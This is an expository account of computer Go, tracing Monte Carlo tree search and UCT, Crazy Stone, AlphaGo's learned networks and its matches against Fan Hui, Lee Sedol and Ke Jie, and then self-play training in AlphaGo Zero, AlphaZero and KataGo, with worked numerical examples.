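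Three years later J. M. Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule, as in Japan, is EXPTIME-complete. This is a stronger result, because some EXPTIME problems are known to need exponential time, so no method can be fast on all positions as boards grow. Robson's positions depend on ko fights. Under superko the exact difficulty is unknown. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, reports only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and needs at most an exponential amount of memory. Restricted forms of the game can still be hard. Crâşmaru and Tromp showed in 2000 that ladders alone are PSPACE-complete, since a ladder on a crowded board can branch. *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (Wolfe, 2002) proved hardness for endgames in which living stones separate the remaining areas of play and each area is simple by itself.

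The theorems don't establish how hard 19×19 Go is, because they concern how difficulty grows as n increases. For any one board size, a finite table exists that lists the right move in every situation. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged this limit and added that their result had no direct bearing on play from an empty board, where corridors like theirs need never appear. The theorems also concern perfect answers in the worst case, so they leave open how well a program can play in ordinary positions.

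### Random games as an evaluation function

The method that finally produced strong programs evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and averaging the scores, rather than applying a formula. In these games, called playouts, each player may make any legal move except one that fills their own one-point eye. By the end the board is nearly full and each group has either been captured or survived, so scoring needs no judgement. Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program of this kind in 1993, but few people took it seriously. Bruno Bouzy and others in Paris took up the idea around 2000.

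Playouts are noisy, and their error shrinks only as 1/√N for N playouts. Coulom writes in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that an estimate accurate to 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. A Go player may have 250 moves to compare. Random players also miss good replies. Suppose White makes a threat that Black can stop with only one of 50 moves. Black, playing at random, finds that move once in 50 games, so the threat looks almost unbeatable even though any competent opponent would answer it.

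In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, dealt with both problems by growing a search tree out of the playouts themselves, in a program called Crazy Stone. This is Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has stored.
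2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Simulation: it plays a random game from that position to the end.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the totals of every position it passed through on the way down.

When the program runs out of time, it can play the move it has visited most. In the example of the threat, it tries Black's replies about equally often during the first few dozen visits. The good reply then has the best record for Black, so the program chooses it more and more often, and White's winning rate after the threat falls. The average gradually comes close to Shannon's minimax value.

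All this depends on the selection step. A program that always followed the best record so far might abandon a good move after one unlucky playout, and one that treated all moves equally would waste most of its time. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for balancing the two in the same year, under the name UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each position the program chooses the move i with the highest value of

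W_i/N_i + c √(ln t / N_i),

where W_i is the number of wins after move i for the player choosing, N_i is the number of playouts that began with it, t is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term is the winning rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the program has tried little. Here are three moves after 35 playouts, with c = 1:

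| Move | Wins / playouts | Winning rate | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| B | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| C | 1 / 5 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

Move A has the best record, but B gets the next playout because ten games are too few to rule it out. If B loses that game, its sum drops to about 1.03 and C, now at 1.05, is next. If C loses too, its sum drops to 0.94 and it gets no more playouts until the total t has grown considerably. Because ln t grows without limit, every move eventually gets another playout. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the choice converges to the best move as the number of playouts goes to infinity. The proof doesn't guarantee that a few million playouts are enough, and a program may take a very long time to find a good move that looks bad at first.

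### From 9×9 to four stones

In its first 100-game matches on a 9×9 board, Crazy Stone beat Indigo, Bouzy's program, in 61% of games. Against GNU Go, a conventional program full of hand-written knowledge, its win rate rose with computing time, from 25% with four minutes per game to 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. Coulom found that most of the losses came from deep tactics such as ladders, which GNU Go read easily. Random players rarely play a long run of correct moves, so Crazy Stone could detect a ladder only if the stored tree covered most of it. It won its games by evaluating the board as a whole better than its opponents did.

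Coulom doubted that searching one tree for the whole board was reasonable on 19×19. Within a year, however, MoGo used UCT to win the 19×19 tournament at the 2007 Computer Olympiad. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and others in France wrote the program. Later programs made their playouts less random. Crazy Stone used about 30,000 automatically generated local patterns to choose moves in playouts and to cut unpromising branches from the tree.

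By 2013 these programs were strong amateurs, and a yearly event in Japan, the Densei-sen, matched the best of them against well-known professionals. Between 2013 and 2015 the programs won three of five games in which they received a four-stone handicap. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013 and Norimoto Yoda in 2014, and the Korean program DolBaram beat Cho Chikun in 2015. Zen, a Japanese program, lost the other two. Cho also won a game in 2015 in which the program received only three stones. Judging by this small sample, the programs were about four stones weaker than professionals, and the gap hadn't clearly narrowed by 2015.

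In its win against Yoda, Crazy Stone was ten points ahead on the board with three small moves left, but it then lost seven of those points by playing inside its own territory, according to the game notes in *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*. It won by 2.5 points after half a point of komi. A program that counts wins in its playouts ignores the margin of victory, so it may throw points away once every move wins. These programs also had more serious weaknesses, among them positions with several fights going on at once and groups living in seki, both listed in Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013). Both require many correct moves in a row, so random play predicts the result poorly.

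Few experts expected the remaining gap to close soon. When a journalist asked Coulom after the 2014 match how long it would take a program to beat a professional without a handicap, he said, "I think maybe ten years," but added that he didn't like making predictions. Big Think reported that year that experts thought it would take at least ten years. In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also estimated about ten years. Forecasts about solving the game were too optimistic. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands thought that programs like theirs should be able to solve the 6×6 board within five years, but nobody has done it yet.

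## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

In October 2015, a program called AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap. About a year and a half earlier, Coulom had guessed that this would take ten more years. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, wrote the program and kept the result secret until January 2016, when Silver and colleagues published their account of how it works. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Crazy Stone did. Its advance was to learn from examples how to choose which moves to look at and how to judge the positions they lead to, both of which earlier programs did badly.

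### Four learned functions

DeepMind began with a policy network that predicts the moves of strong human players. The training data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players of the high amateur ranks from 6 to 9 dan. The team set aside the first million positions for testing. The network's input is the board, together with some facts that ordinary code can work out from it, such as each group's liberties, the age of each stone, and whether a ladder starting at a given point would succeed. Its output is a probability for each legal move. If the human played move a in position s, training changes each weight w in proportion to

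∂ log p(a|s) / ∂w,

which makes that move more probable the next time. After three weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics chips, which are well suited to running neural networks), the network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions. The best result from any other group was 44.4%. With only the stones and the recent moves as input, the network still reached 55.7%.

The network has 13 layers. In the first, each point takes in the 5×5 area around it, and each of the next eleven layers extends that reach by one point. The score for a move therefore depends only on stones up to 13 lines away, which is too short a distance to reach from one corner of the board to the opposite one. The ladder inputs partly make up for this, because the routine that calculates them follows a chase across the whole board.

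A more accurate network did not always make AlphaGo stronger. AlphaGo used a network with an accuracy of 55.4%. A larger network, with its output averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, reached 57.0% and beat AlphaGo's network in 69% of games when both played without search. When both networks guided a search, the larger one won only 5% of games, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

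Even 5 milliseconds is too slow for playouts, which take hundreds of moves each. DeepMind therefore trained a much simpler formula, the fast rollout policy ("rollout" is another word for playout), on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server. It adds up weights for small patterns, mainly the 3×3 area around a possible move and a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last one. It chooses a move in 2 microseconds, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a teaching text on reinforcement learning, calculates to be 1,500 times faster than the policy network. Silver and colleagues give its accuracy as 24.2%. Aja Huang, one of the paper's two lead authors, apparently corrected this to 30% in a June 2016 talk, according to a listener's notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*.

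A network that imitates people learns to play the moves they are likely to make, whether or not those moves win. The third step was to improve a copy of the policy network through self-play. The current version played against a randomly chosen earlier version, so that it wouldn't learn to beat only one opponent. After each game, the program changed the weights using the same formula as before, multiplied by the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This made every move in a won game more probable and every move in a lost game less probable. The method is crude because it treats good moves in a lost game as bad, but the errors largely averaged out over 1.28 million games, which took a day on 50 GPUs. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000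 playouts per move. Earlier networks that had learned only from human games won 11% against Pachi.

The fourth function, the value network, takes a position and estimates the result if the improved policy network played both sides to the end. The estimate is a number between −1 and +1. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to the error, z − v, where v is the estimate and z is the actual result.

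DeepMind first trained the value network on the human games, but it overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples instead of a rule that applied to new ones. The 160,000 games contain about 184 positions each. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could lower its error by memorising who won each game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

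The team fixed this by using only one position from each game. They generated more than 30 million new games, each in three stages. The program picked a number U between 1 and 450 at random, and the network that imitates people played the first U − 1 moves. Move U was a random legal move, which added variety. The improved network then played both sides to the end. The program stored only the position just after the random move, along with the final result. Since no two examples came from the same game, memorising games no longer helped. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

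On positions from expert games, the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 playouts by the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of playouts by the improved policy network while using 15,000 times less computation. However, the value network predicts the outcome of games between two copies of one policy, which may differ from the minimax value. If the result of a position depends on a move that this policy would rarely find, the training examples will tend to be labeled with the wrong result.

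### How AlphaGo chose a move

On its way down the tree, AlphaGo takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √T / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result of earlier visits to that move, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of visits it has had, T is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term is a bonus proportional to the network's probability, and it falls as the visits add up. Under the older UCT rule, a move without visits had an infinite bonus, so the program had to try every legal move at least once. AlphaGo's bonus is finite, so it can leave most of the 250 or so moves untouched.

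At the end of the path, the value network estimates the position's value, v, and the fast policy plays one game from there to the end, with result z. AlphaGo adds the average, (v + z)/2, to the record of every move along the path. Once a move has been visited about 40 times, AlphaGo adds the position after it to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the replies.

Suppose a position has only three legal moves and has had 100 visits.

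| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 59 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.38 | 37 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.02 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Move A gets the next visit. Suppose the value network gives the position at the end of the path +0.20, but the playout ends in a loss, −1. The average is −0.40, which lowers A's Q to 0.052. A's bonus also falls slightly, so its sum is now 0.547. B's sum has risen to 0.552 because T is larger, so B gets the next visit. Move C has the best results so far, though from only four visits. If those results hold up, C will overtake both A and B as their bonuses shrink, even though the policy network gave it a probability of only 2%. A fourth move with a probability of one in 10,000 would take much longer to get a visit. Before its first visit, its bonus would be 0.005 at 100 total visits and 0.5 at a million.

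If time ran out at the moment in the table, AlphaGo would play A, the most visited move. A few lucky results affect a visit count less than they affect an average. If a different move has the highest average, AlphaGo searches for longer. It resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%.

The improved policy network was the stronger player, but the search worked better with probabilities from the original one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when trained on games played by the stronger policy network.

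### What each part contributed

DeepMind measured how much each part contributed by removing parts and playing the resulting programs against one another at five seconds per move. The results are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games, or roughly one amateur rank. In the rows without the policy network, a simpler pattern-based formula supplied the probabilities.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
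|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

The best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were rated 1929 and 1888 on the same scale. AlphaGo's policy network was weaker than both when it played alone, but stronger when combined with a search that used the value network or playouts to judge positions.

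AlphaGo played better with playouts alone than with the value network alone, winning 61% of games between the two versions, even though the value network was more accurate on expert games. Against Crazy Stone with a four-stone handicap, the playout-only version won 53% of its games, the version with only the value network won 12%, and the full program, which combined the two, won 77%. Silver and colleagues say the combination works better because its two parts make different errors. The value network approximates the results of strong play, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak players. The full program also won 494 of 495 even games against other programs.

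Extra hardware helped AlphaGo a great deal at first and then much less. At two seconds per move, its Elo rating rose from 2181 with one GPU to 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. A version spread over many machines reached 3140 with 176 GPUs and 3168 with 280. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 therefore added 278 points, little more than one amateur rank.

### Sixty thousand positions a second

AlphaGo evaluated about 60,000 positions a second, not counting those that playouts only passed through. Deep Blue had examined 200 million chess positions a second, over 3,000 times as many. In one minute AlphaGo could evaluate 3.6 million positions. With 250 legal moves per turn, Go has 15.6 million possible three-move sequences, so a minute wasn't enough to cover them all. The 3.6 million positions are less than one in 10^163 of the legal positions on the board.

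The difference from Deep Blue is even greater when both programs must search to the same depth. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning, a search twelve moves deep in chess examines about 3.7 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue 18 seconds. The same search in Go would have taken AlphaGo about 260 years. AlphaGo instead looked far ahead along a few lines and relied on the policy network to choose them. If the network misjudged an important move, the search might hardly examine it.

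### Four matches

DeepMind later named the main versions of AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives their ratings from a tournament between programs.

| Version | Chips running the networks | Elo | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3144 | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3739 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 |
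| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 | Leading professionals online, December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 |

TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The ratings come mostly from games between programs, which can exaggerate how much stronger a new version is against people.

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional on a scale that rises to 9-dan. Besides the five formal games, he played AlphaGo in five informal ones with only 30 seconds per move and won two, but by prior agreement only the formal games counted. Several experts thought AlphaGo's play in October wouldn't be good enough to beat the very best players. Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo in a landslide.

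The version of AlphaGo that played Lee in Seoul was three to four stones stronger than the one that had beaten Fan, judging by games between the two. Each side had two hours, followed by three extra periods of 60 seconds, under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five ended in resignation. The fifth game was the longest, at 280 moves. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a daily log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, describes that game as close until the very end.

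AlphaGo Master used a newer design that DeepMind had developed for its successor. Unlike that successor, it still learned from human games. It played its 60 online games under the account names Magister and Master. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Ke lost the first game by only half a point, but that gives little indication of how close he came to winning, because AlphaGo, like Crazy Stone, did not take the margin into account.

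### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move came in the second game against Lee. This is the right-hand side of the board, with X for AlphaGo's black stones, O for Lee's white ones and # for Black's 37th move. (Go coordinates leave out the letter i, so column t is the nineteenth.)

```
16   . X . X . . .
15   . . . . X . .
14   . . . O O . .
13   . . . . . . .
12   . . . . . . .
11   . . . O . . .
10   . . # . . . .
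 9   . . . . . . .
 8   . . . . . . .
 7   . . . . . . .
 6   . . . . O . .
 5   . . . X O . .
 4   X . X . O . .
 3   . X O O . . .
     n o p q r s t
```

Lee, as White, had just played q11, and AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit at p10. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Players often do this to a stone on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth, so he could answer by taking territory along that line, which players traditionally considered too much to give away.

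Black gained influence over the centre and lower side in return. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post written the same day, Kierulf (2016) pointed out that p10 made sense of two earlier moves that had looked wrong. The first was move 15 at q5, which people usually play much later, and the second was move 29 at k4, on the lower side. With p10 in place, these stones worked together, and Black eventually got about ten points of territory there. Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind by then, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how p10 connected with Black's other stones.

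Michael Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had looked up the move's probability, which was about one in 10,000. Chris Maddison, who co-developed the policy network, told Haikara, a writer for the University of Toronto, that the network had learned from human games, so this figure reflects how rarely a strong player would choose the move in such a position. AlphaGo played it because the search found better results there than the network's probability suggested. Under the formula published for the 2015 version, a move this improbable gets a bonus of 0.5 after a million visits, which the program could make in under 20 seconds.

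Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" about the move. It also calls the move a winning one, which is harder to establish. The professional An Younggil admired the move but thought that Lee answered it superbly and that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. There is better evidence that the move was sound. In 2019, the much stronger KataGo analysed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* and chose the same point after one preliminary exchange of moves.

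### Move 78

In the fourth game Lee, playing White, took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, planning to break into it late. He had been trying this since the second game, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). AlphaGo was ahead when Lee played his 78th move, a wedge (a stone placed between two opposing stones to separate them). AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180.

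Commentators called the wedge brilliant, but Redmond went through the variations that night and became convinced that it shouldn't have worked. If he was right, AlphaGo still had a winning position after the wedge and lost it with its next move. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, players later discussed L10 as a stronger reply for Black, though one noted that it seemed hard even for professionals to find.

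The more revealing failure was in AlphaGo's evaluation. WGBH (2016) reported that Hassabis tweeted on the day of the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, when its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%. The evaluation didn't reflect the mistake until around move 87. For several moves, AlphaGo was losing but chose its play based on an estimate that it was comfortably ahead.

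Google DeepMind puts the probability of the wedge at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37. The search rule may explain why the wedge was harder for AlphaGo to deal with. Move 37 was a choice at the root of the tree, where every visit begins. To foresee the wedge, AlphaGo had to find it as a reply several moves down, in a position that only a small share of visits reached. Even after 10,000 visits to that position, the published formula gives such a move a bonus of only 0.05. This could explain why AlphaGo did not foresee the wedge, but not why it chose the wrong reply, since it could start its search from the new position once the wedge had been played.

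In his June talk, Huang offered two possible explanations for that, according to the notes in wineandgolover's thread. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. Both could be true, since a more accurate network would have recognised the danger without a deep search. Huang said that the latest version answered the wedge correctly, and the fix seems to have been mostly further training. Somebody asked how many more such holes the network had, but the notes don't record his reply.

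In the fifth game AlphaGo seemed to blunder again at move 58, when it made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of white stones. People watching wondered if the program had broken down as before. Fan later checked the program's figures and reports in *Challenge Match*, his commentary on the game, that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He considered the exchange itself a poor choice but judged that White wasn't behind on the whole board. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, by move 144 it was 92%, and AlphaGo won. An estimate of about 70% had been badly wrong in the previous game, so the number alone wasn't enough to tell whether AlphaGo was really ahead.

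Before Seoul, AlphaGo had won almost every game against other programs, and none of DeepMind's tests had exposed the problem. Lee said after his win that he had managed to find weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). beSUCCESS quotes a statement from DeepMind's side that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". Counting wins mainly measures how a program plays in the positions its opponents usually bring about, because a position that occurs once in hundreds of games hardly affects the total.

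The same limit applies to AlphaGo Master's 63 straight wins in 2016 and 2017. If it had lost 5% of its games against such opponents on average, it would have had only a 4% chance of winning all 63, so its true loss rate was probably lower. But those opponents were trying to win by playing good Go, mostly in fast games. They had no copy of the program to practise on, and couldn't replay a position until they found a move that it misjudged.

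## Learning from self-play alone: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo, 2017 to 2022

AlphaGo first learned from 160,000 human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, given only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues published the method in 2017. Earlier programs that learned Go from self-play, such as NeuroGo in the 1990s, reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero improved on them by running a tree search at every move of its training games and training the network on the results.

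### One network and two targets

AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's four learned functions with a single network that outputs a probability p for each move, including a pass, and a value v between −1 and +1 for the expected result. The input is 17 grids of 19×19 numbers. Sixteen show each player's stones in the current position and the previous seven, and the last shows whose turn it is. The program needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repetition. The input includes no liberty counts or ladder routine.

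The search uses the same formula as AlphaGo's, Q + cP√T/(1 + N), but no playouts. When a visit reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree immediately and takes the network's v as its evaluation. Training repeats four steps:

1. In each position of a game, the program makes 1,600 visits, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and records the share of visits that each move received. These shares are written π.
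2. It plays a move. For the first 30 moves it chooses at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games differ, and after that it plays the most visited move.
3. When the game ends, the computer scores it under the Tromp-Taylor rules. Every stored position receives the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and shifts the weights so that p moves towards π and v towards z.

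The fourth step reduces a quantity called the loss,

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is a sum over all moves a, and it is smallest when p equals π. The third term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. In it, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and c is 0.0001.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the search divides its 1,600 visits like this:

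| Move | p (network) | Visits | π (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 |

The second term of the loss is 1.09. It would be 0.75 if p matched π exactly, so training moves p toward π by making A less probable and B more probable. If the network's value v is +0.2 and the player loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v.

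Play tends to improve because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Here the network preferred A, but the search looked at the positions after B and found them better. Once training has raised B's probability in p, the next search of a similar position starts with B and can use its visits to examine the moves that follow. The value output improves too, because it learns from games in which both sides searched before every move. Unlike in AlphaGo's self-play stage, each move has its own target, so a good move can become more probable even if the player lost the game.

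At the start of training, p and v are meaningless, and only the scores of finished games are reliable. The value output can learn from those scores which late positions are won, and the search can then use it to judge slightly earlier moves.

The loop can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If p is close to zero for a good move, the search never visits it, so π is zero too and training keeps p low. To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of each search, with the noise making up a quarter of the total. A new network is also not guaranteed to be better than the last, so DeepMind had each candidate play 400 games against the current best network and replaced the old one only if the candidate won more than 55%. A network of equal strength would pass that test about 2% of the time.

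Training on the game result z has a weakness that AlphaGo's value training also had, and noise cannot fully remove it. The same player plays both sides, so if they misjudge a group in the same way, both may miss the moves that would expose the error.

### Three days, then forty

DeepMind ran the self-play training loop twice, starting from random weights each time. The networks consisted of residual blocks. Each block is a pair of layers whose output is added to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

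| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match of 100 games | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Zero's first network overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. In their match, AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee on 48. If the training games averaged about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's search made about 1.6 × 10^12 visits to positions in three days of self-play, or about one visit for every 10^158 legal positions.

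After three hours of training, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of life and death and of territory. A game from hour 70 included several fights and a complicated ko, and White won by half a point. The program learned ladders surprisingly late, probably because weak players, like the random ones in Crazy Stone's playouts, rarely play them out.

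Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games to find out what human games would have added. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still matched more of the moves in a set of professional games, 54.3% against 49.0% for the self-taught one. The self-taught network was better at predicting who had won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

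These results prove that Go programs don't need human games, but they are weaker evidence that human games do harm. AlphaGo Master, which shared the new design but started from human games and kept some hand-made inputs, was rated only 327 Elo points below the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero and more than 1,100 above AlphaGo Lee. Much of the improvement came from the network's design. When DeepMind trained several designs on the same games, residual blocks added over 600 points, and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. The combined network was faster, but the larger benefit was that it generalised better.

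### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features peculiar to Go. DeepMind removed most of them to produce AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, with a separate network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), list the changes:

- The value output predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn.
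- The program makes no use of symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and had turned the board at random before each evaluation.
- A single network plays all the training games and changes continually, without a 55% test.
- All three games use the same settings, except for the amount of noise and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

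AlphaZero trained on Go for 13 days, with 5,000 TPUs generating the self-play games. It then won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, even though AlphaGo Zero had used the board's symmetry to get eight times as much data from each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary report, had stated that AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 after 34 hours of training. In that run, AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself. It used 800 visits per move, half the number AlphaGo Zero used.

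DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero*, calls the losing program "the strongest Go player known". That description fits the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, but AlphaZero played the version trained for three days, which had 20 blocks and 700,000 training steps. AlphaZero's score of 61% corresponds to a lead of about 78 Elo points over that version, so the match doesn't show whether AlphaZero was stronger than the best AlphaGo Zero.

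AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the champion program Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6, although it examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, while Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which chess programmers had long considered superior. The 2017 report argues that Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network because it averages many estimates, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search repeatedly takes the highest or lowest estimate, which carries the largest errors up to the root of the search tree.

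For example, suppose a hundred positions are all exactly even and the network's estimates have independent random errors of typical size 0.1. The average of the hundred estimates will be off by about 0.01, while the highest will be about 0.25 too high. Averaging has this advantage only if the errors are independent. If all hundred positions contain the same dead group and the network evaluates it as alive, the errors have the same sign and averaging doesn't reduce them.

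### Programs that anyone could run

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so other people rebuilt them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, which trained for several years on volunteers' computers. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 27,000 GPU-days. A preliminary version of ELF, searching 80,000 visits per move, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues point out that 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%.

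KataGo also started from random play and used no human games, but it needed far less computing. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained the first published version for 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 513 GPU-days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that it overtook ELF's final network with roughly a fiftieth of the computing. Wu began with a small, fast network and trained larger ones on the same games, switching to each once it had caught up.

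| Blocks × channels | In use until day | Games so far | Elo relative to ELF | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1276 | strong amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

Channels are the numbers the network calculates for each point at each layer. The ratings are for 1,600 visits per move. In three matches of 400 games each against ELF, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games, whether the programs had equal visits or equal time.

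Wang and colleagues write that KataGo beat both ELF and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days. The comparison with Leela Zero needs care because its last few networks had 40 blocks and were much stronger than ELF. Wu makes the narrower claim that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. That figure is approximate because bugs affected Leela Zero's early training and some of its later training used games from ELF.

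### How KataGo saved computing time

The network's two outputs benefit from different kinds of training games. The value output gets only one result per game, so it improves faster with many quick games than with a few slow ones. The policy output gets a target at every move, but the target is of little use unless the search was long enough to produce a different result from the network's own. In earlier informal tests, the best number of visits for training the policy was near AlphaZero's 800.

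Wu's solution was to vary the length of the search at random, which he called playout cap randomisation. On a quarter of its turns, KataGo searches up to 1,000 visits and stores the position for training. On the other turns it searches up to 200, with no noise, and stores nothing. During the first two days the limits were 600 and 100. The later limits average 400 visits per move, so KataGo plays 2.5 times as many games as it could with 1,000 visits at every turn. Of each 400 visits, 250 go into the long searches that train the policy, so the number of policy examples falls by only three-eighths. Wu also tried five fixed limits between 100 and 600, which all learned more slowly.

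A second change improved the use of random noise. In AlphaGo Zero, noise might earn an unlikely move one visit, and if the first evaluation was poor the search would drop it, even if the move was good. KataGo guarantees that any move at the root that has had a visit will get at least

√(2 P T)

visits, where P is its probability including noise and T is the total number of visits so far. With P = 0.02 and T = 900, that makes six.

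Most of these moves really are bad, however, and counting the forced visits in π would teach the network to play them. KataGo therefore removes the forced visits before it calculates π. It subtracts up to the forced number from each move except the most visited one, but stops if the formula would then have chosen that move over the most visited one. It also drops any move left with a single visit. If the six visits in the example found nothing useful, the target for that move becomes zero instead of 0.7%. If they revealed a strong move, the search will have given it many more visits than the forced number, and those extra visits still count towards π.

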